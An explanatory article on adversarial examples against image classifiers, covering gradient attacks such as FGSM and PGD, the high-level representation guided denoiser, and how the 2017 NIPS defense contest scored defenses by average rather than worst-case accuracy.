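# Denoising and input-purification defenses against adversarial examples, and how they fared under adaptive attack

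## What are adversarial examples, and what does purifying an input mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that most people would not notice, and the classifier puts the altered picture in the wrong class even though it classified the original correctly. Purification defenses try to remove the attacker's changes before the input reaches the classifier. The best-known early purifier, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) from Tsinghua University, won the defense track of a 2017 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Within months, attacks that took the denoiser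 into account cut its accuracy to 0%.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed how much they differ from random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a neural network still classified 51% of the images correctly after random noise had made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

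### How much the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so researchers limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. The attacker adds a change δ to an image x, whose correct label is y, and gives the result to a classifier f. Under the most common budget, ℓ∞ (or max-norm), x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and no pixel value has changed by more than ε.

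A digital image usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which is why ε appears as a fraction. With ε = 4/255, an attack can change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. With ε = 16/255, the range is 104 to 136. The attack can change every value in the image by up to ε at once, as long as each stays between 0 and 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16/255 or less in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

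Changes this small do damage because their effects add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has 100,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01. If an attacker shifts each input by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, all the effects add together and the output moves by about 16. If the signs of the shifts are random, the effects mostly cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.05.

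Researchers use the ℓ∞ rule for convenience. Others count how many pixels change (ℓ0) or measure Euclidean distance (ℓ2), and real attackers need not respect any of these limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such budgets highly limited but defend them as useful, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

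An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, a large photo collection sorted into 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which yields mistakes such as labeling a dog as an airplane.

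### Three attacks that follow the gradient

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to lower a loss J(x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability for the image x. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute ∇ₓJ, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss.

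The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, uses that gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

FGSM moves each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within that budget could raise it more. With ε = 0.25, FGSM drove a simple classifier's error on MNIST to 99.9%. This budget is large, but it suits MNIST because the images are almost entirely black and white.

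Deep networks are only roughly linear, and one big step can miss. The iterative form, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, takes many small ones:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and after every step the clip function limits each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the 0–255 range. The team changed each value by 1 per step, taking 5 steps when ε was 4 and 20 when ε was 16. They compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but larger values reduced it little further until ε reached 32. The iterative attacks made finer changes, which left the picture recognizable and fooled the classifier more often.

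Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, adds a random start:

x₀ = x + u,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The starting shift u is a random point within the budget, and Π projects each new image back into the allowed region, which under the ℓ∞ rule is the same clipping as before. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), written by the organizers of the 2017 contest, calls the name PGD confusing because the method differs from the iterative method only in its starting point. However, the random start lets an attacker try again from several places. For a targeted version of any of these attacks, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

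A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Defenders want to know the worst case over every allowed δ, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that this is usually intractable to compute exactly. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness unless someone supplies a proof.

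### Why examples transfer between models

All three formulas need the target's gradient. An attacker who lacks it can compute the gradient on a different model and hope that the resulting example also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training networks on separate halves of MNIST's training images. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused only 5.9% error on a network trained on the other. Enlarging the changes to the images by more than half raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

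Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because a perturbation only needs to be large enough and point broadly along the target model's gradient, not hit one exact point, and because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. In their test, when a deep network and a simple linear-style classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that their explanation accounts for only part of the transfer.

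In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features" in natural images, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can flip. They perturbed training images until a standard model classified them as another class, then relabeled them with that wrong class, so that the whole set looked mislabeled to a person. A new model trained on this set did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The same changes will fool two models that learn the same fragile patterns.

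*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent explanation, based on how networks store what they learn. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and pushing on one disturbs others. In small synthetic models, the rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of these directions became more alike. The evidence on realistic image classifiers is less direct, and the paper presents its explanation as a complement to the older ones.

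The contest organizers reported that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data, and recommended building each example against several models at once. The choice of source model matters a great deal. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on models hardened by adversarial training, described below, transfer more widely than examples made on ordinary models. A low success rate may reflect a poor match between source and target, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns, so it doesn't by itself show that the target is robust.

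### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. For a defended classifier, four levels of knowledge recur:

- An oblivious attacker has the bare classifier, weights included, and is unaware that a defense is in place.
- A transfer attacker has no access to the target and builds examples on a model of their own.
- An attacker with query access can submit images and read off the labels, sometimes with probabilities. They can train a substitute model on the answers, or search directly with methods that need no gradient.
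- A white-box attacker knows the whole defended model, including the defense and its parameters.

These attackers can't be strictly ranked by knowledge, since an oblivious attacker knows more about the classifier than a transfer attacker does but may know less about the defense. Papers also use the terms differently. In the HGD paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues report results against "white-box" attacks on the classifier without its denoiser, and concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word.

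An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed it to defeat the particular defense in use. Someone with full white-box access who runs PGD at its default settings has not made an adaptive attack, and may fail merely because the defense makes gradients useless (gradient masking). Someone who knows only what kind of defense is in place can make an adaptive attack without white-box access by training a copy of the defense, crafting an attack against the copy and transferring the result. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks, which blurs a distinction that matters for purifiers.

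In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and showed how much it can matter whether an attack targets the defense. One method retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks, which don't account for the detector. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

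Liao and colleagues thought white-box attacks less likely in practical systems and put more weight on stopping other attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that defenders should plan for white-box attacks, citing Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a replaceable secret, such as a key or a fresh random draw, but cannot count on hiding the method. They also note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to weaker attackers, but not the reverse. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, except as a bare minimum.

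### Purifying the input

A purifier is a function D that processes the image before the classifier f, so the defended model is f(D(x)). On clean images f(D(x)) should still equal y, and f(D(x + δ)) should equal y for every δ within the budget. But the combination is itself a classifier, so a white-box attacker can search for a δ that makes the combined model misclassify the image. If D is an ordinary neural network, the attacker can backpropagate through it as easily as through f.

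Denoising is an appealing defense because the attacker's addition to the image looks like noise, and engineers have long known how to remove noise. Liao and colleagues called it "a natural idea". It also leaves the classifier unchanged, which is useful when the classifier took a lot of data and computing to train.

Most early purifiers were existing tools. Liao and colleagues credit Gu and Rigazio with first proposing denoising autoencoders for this purpose. These networks compress a corrupted image and reconstruct a clean one. Osadchy and colleagues tried filters, including the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors. Das and colleagues used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

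There were early reasons to doubt that purification would work. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled the classifier, although the attack did not account for the printer or camera. The contest organizers added that the perturbations may look like fine-grained noise only because human vision picks out the fine detail; blurring often reveals a substantial coarse component, which a filter for fine detail would leave behind. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, much of what a purifier has to remove is useful signal for the classifier.

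The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly, in effect minimizing the loss under the worst perturbation the attack can find. In an early trial, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method is slow because each round of training needs fresh attacks, and in 2017 only FGSM was fast enough to use on ImageNet. It also tends to protect better against the kind of attack and perturbation size used in training than against others.

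## How did the high-level representation guided denoiser work?

Liao and colleagues arrived at HGD after a more obvious purifier had failed. They first trained a network D to restore clean images pixel by pixel, using pairs that each held a clean photograph x and an attacked copy x*. The loss was the total absolute difference between the clean pixels and the denoised ones:

L = ‖x − D(x*)‖₁

This network, called the pixel guided denoiser, passed its output to Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier it was meant to protect. The classifier's weights stayed fixed.

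The pixel guided denoiser removed noise without improving accuracy on one set of test images, which came from attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255. It reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. But Inception v3 classified only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% with no defense.

Liao and colleagues report in their supplement that denoising removed about three-quarters of the pixel error from FGSM images, but accuracy on them fell from 23.9% to 21.8%. The pattern of the remaining error must have mattered more than its amount, because the denoiser changed clean images by almost as much as the error it left on attacked ones, yet accuracy on clean images dropped only from 76.7% to 75.3%.

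The team saw a similar result with a second design, a denoising autoencoder whose narrow middle section loses fine detail. Its pixel error on the same test images was more than twice the first design's, but the classifier got 36.7% of them right. Accuracy on clean images fell to 58.3%, and the team dropped the design.

### How small errors grow inside the classifier

To see where the leftover noise did its damage, Liao and colleagues followed it through Inception v3 layer by layer. Write f_l(x) for the outputs of layer l when the network processes the clean image x, and x_p for a perturbed version of that image. The team measured the relative change at each layer:

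E_l(x_p, x) = |f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)| / |f_l(x)|

If E_l is 0.1, the outputs of layer l have changed by a tenth of their total size. The team computed E_l for 30 images from an iterative attack at ε = 16/255, comparing adversarial images, pixel-denoised images and images with random noise. The denoised images were initially closer to the clean ones than the adversarial images were, but their error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was far above the error from random noise and close to that of the untreated adversarial images. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect. The predicted class depends directly on the top layer, so the classifier still made mistakes.

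Thirty images is a small sample, but *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports the same growth in other networks. Quantization rounds a network's internal values to save memory and computation. At the first layer, rounding removed perturbations of up to about 3/255. With larger perturbations, it pushed values into the wrong bin and increased the error. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the relative error grew with depth, so a small change to the image could become large enough for rounding to make it worse.

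Lin and colleagues explain the growth with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a network of n layers, φ₁ to φₙ, the product of the layers' constants limits the constant of the whole:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) × Lip(φ₂) × … × Lip(φₙ)

If each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the whole network may stretch it by up to 58 times. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) bounds the stretch of a single layer by the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

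A change approaches these upper limits only if it points in the directions that the layers amplify most. Random noise spreads over all directions, so most of it is not amplified much. An attacker who follows the gradient looks for the directions that the layers amplify most. This would explain why the pixel guided denoiser failed, since it could remove most of a perturbation and still leave a remainder in those directions.

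### Moving the loss into the classifier

One remedy is to train the classifier so that its layers don't stretch their inputs, and Lin and colleagues took that route. Liao and colleagues left the classifier alone and changed the denoiser's loss. HGD's loss compares the classifier's internal outputs instead of the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁

In each training step, the clean photograph goes through the classifier, which gives f_l(x). The attacked copy goes through the denoiser and then the same classifier, which gives f_l(D(x*)). The loss is the total absolute difference between the two. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, but training adjusts only the denoiser's weights. A tiny pixel error that the classifier would amplify therefore raises the loss far more than a larger error that barely affects the classifier.

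The team tried three versions of HGD:

- The feature guided denoiser (FGD) compares the outputs of the topmost convolutional layer, written l = −2 because the team counts back from the end. These outputs still record where in the picture each feature appears, so they give the denoiser a detailed target.
- The logits guided denoiser (LGD) compares the logits (l = −1), the 1,000 class scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities.
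- The class label guided denoiser (CGD) makes no comparison with the clean image. It uses the classifier's ordinary loss, J(D(x*), y), and therefore needs the correct label of every training image. The other two versions need no labels.

Researchers still judge purifiers by the classifier's internal features. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) proposes a purifier based on a diffusion model, a generative network that forms images by removing noise in steps. It compares purified images with the originals in the classifier's feature space, because an adversarial image can be close to the original in pixels and still fool the classifier.

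### The network and its training

All three versions use the same architecture as the pixel guided denoiser, so differences between them come from the loss. The architecture is a U-Net, a design that other researchers had used to outline structures in medical images. The first half of the network halves the image's width and height four times, so that later layers can take in larger parts of the picture. The second half enlarges the result in four stages. Lateral connections link the two halves at each resolution, so fine detail can cross directly instead of passing through the narrow middle, where the autoencoder loses it.

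The U-Net outputs an estimate of the noise, d̂, which the defense subtracts from the input:

D(x*) = x* − d̂

Predicting the noise is easier than redrawing the whole photograph. A U-Net that outputs zero everywhere already returns its input intact.

To train the denoiser, Liao and colleagues took 30 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and attacked each photograph in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks used FGSM. Three of these each targeted one network (Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 or a 50-layer ResNet), and the fourth targeted all three together. The other three attacks used iterative FGSM against the three networks together, with 2, 4 and 8 steps. The budget for each image was a random whole number from 1 to 16, divided by 255. Training took 20 to 30 passes through the data on six graphics processors.

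The team competed in the NIPS contest as TSAIL and later released the training code and model checkpoints for its entry as *Guided-Denoise*.

To test the denoiser, the team attacked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The "white-box" test set used FGSM against Inception v3 and four-step iterative FGSM against the same three networks together. The black-box set used the same two methods against Inception v4, which had played no part in training. Each attack ran with perturbation limits of 4/255 and 16/255.

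The team made the "white-box" images with oblivious attacks, which targeted the bare classifiers rather than the combined model f(D(x)) that includes the denoiser. The training data already contained other photographs perturbed with the same two attacks, so the test measured whether HGD can undo familiar kinds of perturbation on new pictures.

### The published results

HGD worked very well by that measure. The table shows the percentage of images each defense classified correctly, and it uses "white-box" as the paper does.

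| Test images | No defense | Pixel guided denoiser | Ensemble adversarial training | FGD | LGD | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| "White-box", 4/255 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 69.8 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| "White-box", 16/255 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 73.2 |
| Black-box, 4/255 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Black-box, 16/255 | 41.0 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

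Changing the loss raised accuracy on the harder "white-box" images from 13.8% to 69.2% for LGD, while accuracy on clean images was half a percentage point lower than with no defense. The team made LGD its default because it best balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images. CGD did better on the "white-box" images but worse on clean ones. It even scored higher on lightly attacked images than on clean ones, perhaps because it was trained only on attacked images.

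LGD's accuracy varied by attack, which the averages don't show. At ε = 16/255, it was 74.2% against FGSM on Inception v3 but only 64.1% against the iterative attack on three networks.

The strongest alternative in the table is ensemble adversarial training, which Liao and colleagues regarded as the best existing defense on ImageNet. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to fix a flaw in adversarial training with one-step attacks. A network trained that way can reduce its loss by distorting its own gradients so that one-step attacks fail, instead of becoming robust. They therefore added adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, which the network in training can't influence. They designed the method to defend against transfer attacks, and reported that the resulting models were not robust to white-box iterative attacks.

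The "white-box" images in the main comparison were made by attacking other networks, so they were transfer attacks for the adversarially trained network. Liao and colleagues also attacked that network directly. At ε = 16/255, its accuracy on the new images was 61.7%, higher than the 58.0% in the table. Direct attacks should do more damage than transferred ones, so the result suggests that the network's gradients were still masked. Neither this network nor the denoiser had faced a strong attack designed to defeat it.

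HGD had a clearer advantage in how little training it needed. Tramèr and colleagues trained their Inception v3 models for 280 passes through ImageNet's training images, using 50 machines. HGD needed only 30,000 of those images because it started with a finished classifier and learned only to correct for attacks. An LGD placed in front of the adversarially trained network, and trained with that network as its guide, reached 72.5% accuracy on the harder "white-box" images. Its black-box results were almost the same as those of LGD with an ordinary Inception v3.

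### Other networks and unseen classes

Because HGD leaves the classifier unchanged, a defender can place a trained denoiser in front of a different network. Liao and colleagues tested this by using an LGD guided by Inception v3 to protect a ResNet. On the harder "white-box" images, the Inception-guided LGD raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for an LGD guided by the ResNet itself. On the harder black-box images, it raised accuracy from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for the ResNet-guided LGD.

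To test whether the denoiser needed to have seen the classes it protected, the team trained an LGD on images from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy was 73.9% and 65.7% on the "white-box" images at the two perturbation budgets, and 74.8% and 72.2% on the black-box ones. These figures are close to those of the LGD trained on all classes, which suggests that the denoiser had learned more about perturbations than about particular objects. The classes were new only to the denoiser, since Inception v3 had trained on all 1,000, and the attack methods were unchanged.

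Experiments with several denoisers at once suggest that transfer has limits. The team trained a second LGD with the adversarially trained network as its guide. When the first LGD alone fed both that network and the ordinary Inception v3, averaging the two classifiers' logits gave 75.6% accuracy on the milder "white-box" images. Adding the second LGD, so that each denoiser fed both classifiers, lowered accuracy to 69.9%. This was probably because the second LGD protected the ordinary Inception v3 poorly, but the team did not test that pairing by itself.

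Accuracy was highest, at 77.4%, when each denoiser fed only the classifier that had guided it. The contest entry also paired each of its four classifiers with its own feature-guided denoiser.

### Why HGD makes images noisier

LGD, a variant of HGD, reduced the error E_l at the top layer of Inception v3 to nearly the level that random noise causes, as it was trained to do. But its output images were farther from the clean originals, measured in pixels, than the adversarial inputs were.

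Liao and colleagues plotted the attacker's change to each pixel value, x* − x, against the amount that the denoiser subtracted, x* − D(x*). A perfect denoiser would subtract exactly what the attacker had added, so the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The pixel guided denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the perturbation. LGD's slope was above 1, so it tended to overcorrect. With a slope of 1.2, for example, it would subtract 12 from a pixel value that the attacker had raised by 10, leaving it 2 below the original. LGD's points also scattered widely around the line, which added further noise.

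The team then tested whether the pixel guided denoiser had failed only because it subtracted too little. Doubling its noise estimate brought the slope close to 1 and raised accuracy on the harder "white-box" images from 13.8% to 50.8%, still well below LGD's 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell to 73.7%. The strength of the correction accounts for much of the gap between the two denoisers, and the rest presumably comes from differences in which changes they make.

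Liao and colleagues concluded from the slope and the scatter that LGD may denoise images "in a relatively aggressive way". HGD is trained to bring the classifier's outputs back to what they would be for the clean image, whether or not the picture looks cleaner. It adds a pattern to the image that counteracts the effect of the attack's small pattern on those outputs.

Later researchers built a defense on this principle directly. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) places a layer in front of the classifier that searches for a perturbation γ to add to each input:

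γ = argmin over ζ of J(x + ζ, ŷ(x))

Here ŷ(x) is the label the classifier already gives the input, so the layer increases the classifier's confidence in its first answer. HGD learned from pairs of clean and attacked images, so it can overturn a wrong first answer.

Other purifiers also seem to work without restoring the original image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped how filters, JPEG compression and diffusion-based purifiers respond to small changes in different parts of an image. They found that these defenses rarely reverse a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it, smoothing many regions into a consistent response.

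If HGD works by adding a learned counter-pattern, its protection should depend on which attacks were in its training set. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that it depends on how well that set represents possible attacks. They suggested adding other kinds of attack, or having another network generate new ones while the denoiser trains.

### A stronger ensemble attack

The supplement contains a harder test of this dependence. The team built new adversarial examples against five networks at once: VGG-16, a 152-layer ResNet, Inception v2, Inception v4, and an Inception-ResNet v2 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. They used FGSM and eight-step iterative FGSM. The accuracies, in percent, were:

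| Attack | No defense | Ensemble adversarial training | LGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4/255 | 54.5 | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 33.6 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| Iterative, 4/255 | 53.0 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterative, 16/255 | 22.8 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Liao and colleagues concluded that LGD still outperformed ensemble adversarial training "by a large margin". That is true for FGSM, where LGD led by 20 points at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Against the iterative attack, it led by 1.6 points at 4/255 and only 0.1 at 16/255.

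LGD's 59.4% is also almost 13 points below its result on the harder black-box images in the main table. The new attack caused this drop without using knowledge of the denoiser. The denoiser had even been trained on eight-step iterative FGSM attacks, though against a different group of networks.

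## What did the 2017 NeurIPS defense contest measure?

The contest ranked each defense by its average accuracy against all submitted attacks, almost all of which were built without any knowledge of that defense. HGD came first with 95.3%. Its accuracy was 11.8% against the most effective attack, but the ranking did not consider worst-case accuracy separately.

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organized the contest. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017) lists it as one of five competitions accepted from 23 proposals and gives its dates as July 4 to October 1. There was no prize money, but the best teams could present their work at the conference. The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, wanted defenses to face attacks that the defenders had not chosen, because a defense can pass all its inventor's tests and still fail against an attack the inventor did not foresee.

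### The rules

The contest had three tracks. Teams in the first two wrote attack programs, untargeted in one track and targeted in the other, and teams in the third wrote defenses. They uploaded their code through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense on their own machines. The final round went as follows:

- The organizers divided 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
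- Each attack program received a batch and its budget, and had 500 seconds to return altered images. Targeted attacks also received the class they had to produce for each image.
- The organizers clipped any change that went over the budget.
- Each defense then had 500 seconds to label each batch of altered images.

The programs ran in isolated containers, so an attack could not query a defense, and attackers and defenders had the same deadline. Attackers therefore had to rely on transfer from other models. Teams could test their programs in three optional development rounds in August and September, which used a separate set of 1,000 images. The scores gave some feedback but did not show how any defense worked.

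Attackers could still guess what kinds of defense they would face. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defense smoothed each image, reported that some of the best attackers had developed smooth perturbations during the contest. These fooled smoothing defenses up to 50–60% of the time.

The time limit of five seconds per image also restricted the attackers. The attack that won the untargeted track ran ten gradient steps against eight networks, which took 423 of the 500 seconds allowed on a typical batch. An attacker outside the contest could spend hours on one image.

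The organizers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that no team could have trained on them. They labeled the pictures with an existing ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. This probably favored pictures that are easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues state that the organizers chose an "easy" set on purpose. Their adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, a baseline in the contest, classified 97.9% of the unaltered contest images correctly, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet. HGD's 95.3% is therefore not comparable with the accuracies of around 70% in the HGD paper, where accuracy was only 76% even on clean images.

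### The two scores

Let A be the set of attacks that counted, N the number of images, and a(xₖ) the altered version that attack a made of image xₖ, whose correct label is yₖ. The organizers ranked each defense d by its average score:

average(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

The square brackets equal 1 if the defense gave the correct label and 0 if it did not. After the contest, the organizers also computed a worst-case score, which is the defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

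worst(d) = minₐ (1/N) · Σₖ [d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ]

They scored attacks in the same way, by averaging over the defenses. An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defense gave a wrong label, and a targeted attack earned one only when the defense gave the target label.

The final round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that its second-placed defense faced all 156 attacks, but the scores imply 145. HGD earned 691,044 points with an average score of 0.953164. Dividing the points by the average gives 725,000, or 5,000 images from each of 145 attacks, and the other defenses' scores give the same total.

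The difference comes from the contest's exclusion rule, which counted an attack only if it processed every image without crashing or running out of time. 11 of the 156 attacks must have failed to do so. The organizers applied the same rule to defenses when scoring the attacks, and judging from the attackers' points, 105 of the 107 defenses counted.

### The results

The table shows the top five defenses, the defense with the best worst-case score, and the organizers' strongest baseline. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives the median time for a batch of 100 images.

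| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (HGD) | 95.3 | 11.8 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 17 |

Ranking by the worst case would have reversed the order of the top four and put Rafael Moraes first. Kurakin and colleagues summarized HGD's winning result as 95% accuracy on all adversarial images from all attacks. That figure is correct for the 725,000 images taken together, but readers could easily take it to mean that HGD did about that well against each attack.

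One failure hardly changes an average over 145 attacks. If a defense scores 96% against 144 attacks and 12% against the last one, its average is still

(144 × 96 + 12) / 145 ≈ 95.4

HGD's results were very close to this. It classified only 592 of the 5,000 images from its worst attack correctly, and that attack caused 13% of its errors. Without it, HGD's average accuracy would have been 95.9% instead of 95.3%. HGD led second place by so much that it would still have won if four more attacks had cut its accuracy to 0%.

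The published table gives only the lowest of HGD's 145 results, so it does not show how many other attacks did similar damage. HGD's average corresponds to 33,956 errors in total, enough for at most seven attacks as harmful as the worst one.

### How weak attacks raised the averages

The average gave every attack the same weight, and many of the attacks were weak. The organizers' FGSM attack, which takes a single gradient step, fooled defenses 34.6% of the time. It ranked 44th of 91 in the untargeted track, so about half of the untargeted attacks did worse.

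The targeted attacks were even weaker. The best one produced its chosen label 40.2% of the time, whereas the best untargeted attack caused some error 78.2% of the time. Every targeted attack had at least one defense against which it never produced its chosen label. TSAIL won this track too, although the team had not seen its targeted examples transfer to unfamiliar models.

A targeted attack that misses its chosen class can still cause a different mistake, and the defense then loses a point. In experiments by a team called FatFingers, targeted examples made on one network lowered the accuracy of others but almost never produced the intended label. The success rates in the targeted track therefore understate the harm to defenses. Even so, an attack that aims for one class out of 1,000 gives up many easier ways to cause an error.

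At most 91 of the 145 counted attacks were untargeted, so at least 54, more than a third, were targeted. If HGD classified 98% of the images from targeted attacks correctly, about the baseline network's accuracy on unaltered images, its average against the untargeted attacks would have been 93% or 94%. The targeted attacks would then have added about two points to its score. They would also have raised the average of any other defense that was more accurate against them than against the untargeted attacks.

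The organizers' scores for the attacks show how much worse defenses did against strong attacks. For each untargeted attack, Kurakin and colleagues computed the success rate against the defense that resisted it best. An attack by Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile had the highest such rate, 34.1%. Every defense included in the calculation, almost certainly including HGD, therefore classified at most 65.9% of Huang's images correctly.

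The same reasoning applies to the other attacks in the top five, whose lowest success rates were 33.2%, 27.2%, 13.6% and 13.5%. No defense can have averaged more than 76% against these five attacks. To finish with 95.3% overall, HGD must have averaged at least 96% against the remaining 140.

A different way of averaging would have changed the attackers' ranking. One participant ranked the attacks with a method resembling PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. The fourth-placed untargeted attack then came first. Its makers, a team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, took this as a sign that it was especially effective against the top defenses.

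The team had trained a network to turn a photograph directly into an adversarial example, rather than following gradients for each image. The network tended to erase fine textures and add patterns resembling a jigsaw puzzle, and many classifiers labeled the results as jigsaw puzzles. Preferred Networks suggested the attack was hard to defend against because it differed from the others. That is plausible for HGD, which had been trained only on FGSM and its iterative variants.

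### The winning entry

Liao and colleagues built their entry from four existing classifiers. Two of them, an Inception v3 and the Inception-ResNet v2 that was also the contest baseline, had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The other two were a 152-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNeXt, a related design. The team trained a separate feature guided denoiser for each classifier. The entry averaged the four classifiers' logits and chose the class with the highest average. It was faster than the other leading defenses, taking less than half as long per batch as the second-placed one.

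For the contest, the team used a harsher training set than the one in its main experiments. It took 15,000 photographs and made 14 versions of each, for a total of 210,000 images:

- One version was the unaltered photograph.
- One had random noise, which moved each pixel value up or down by 16.
- Three came from FGSM, against one, two or three networks.
- Nine came from iterative attacks against seven or eight networks at once.

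Three of the nine iterative attacks began with a quick attack and tried stronger ones, up to 20 steps long, until the image fooled all eight networks or no stronger attack was left. Every perturbation used a budget of 16/255, the largest in the contest, instead of a random one, so the denoisers had to handle the three smaller contest budgets without having trained on them.

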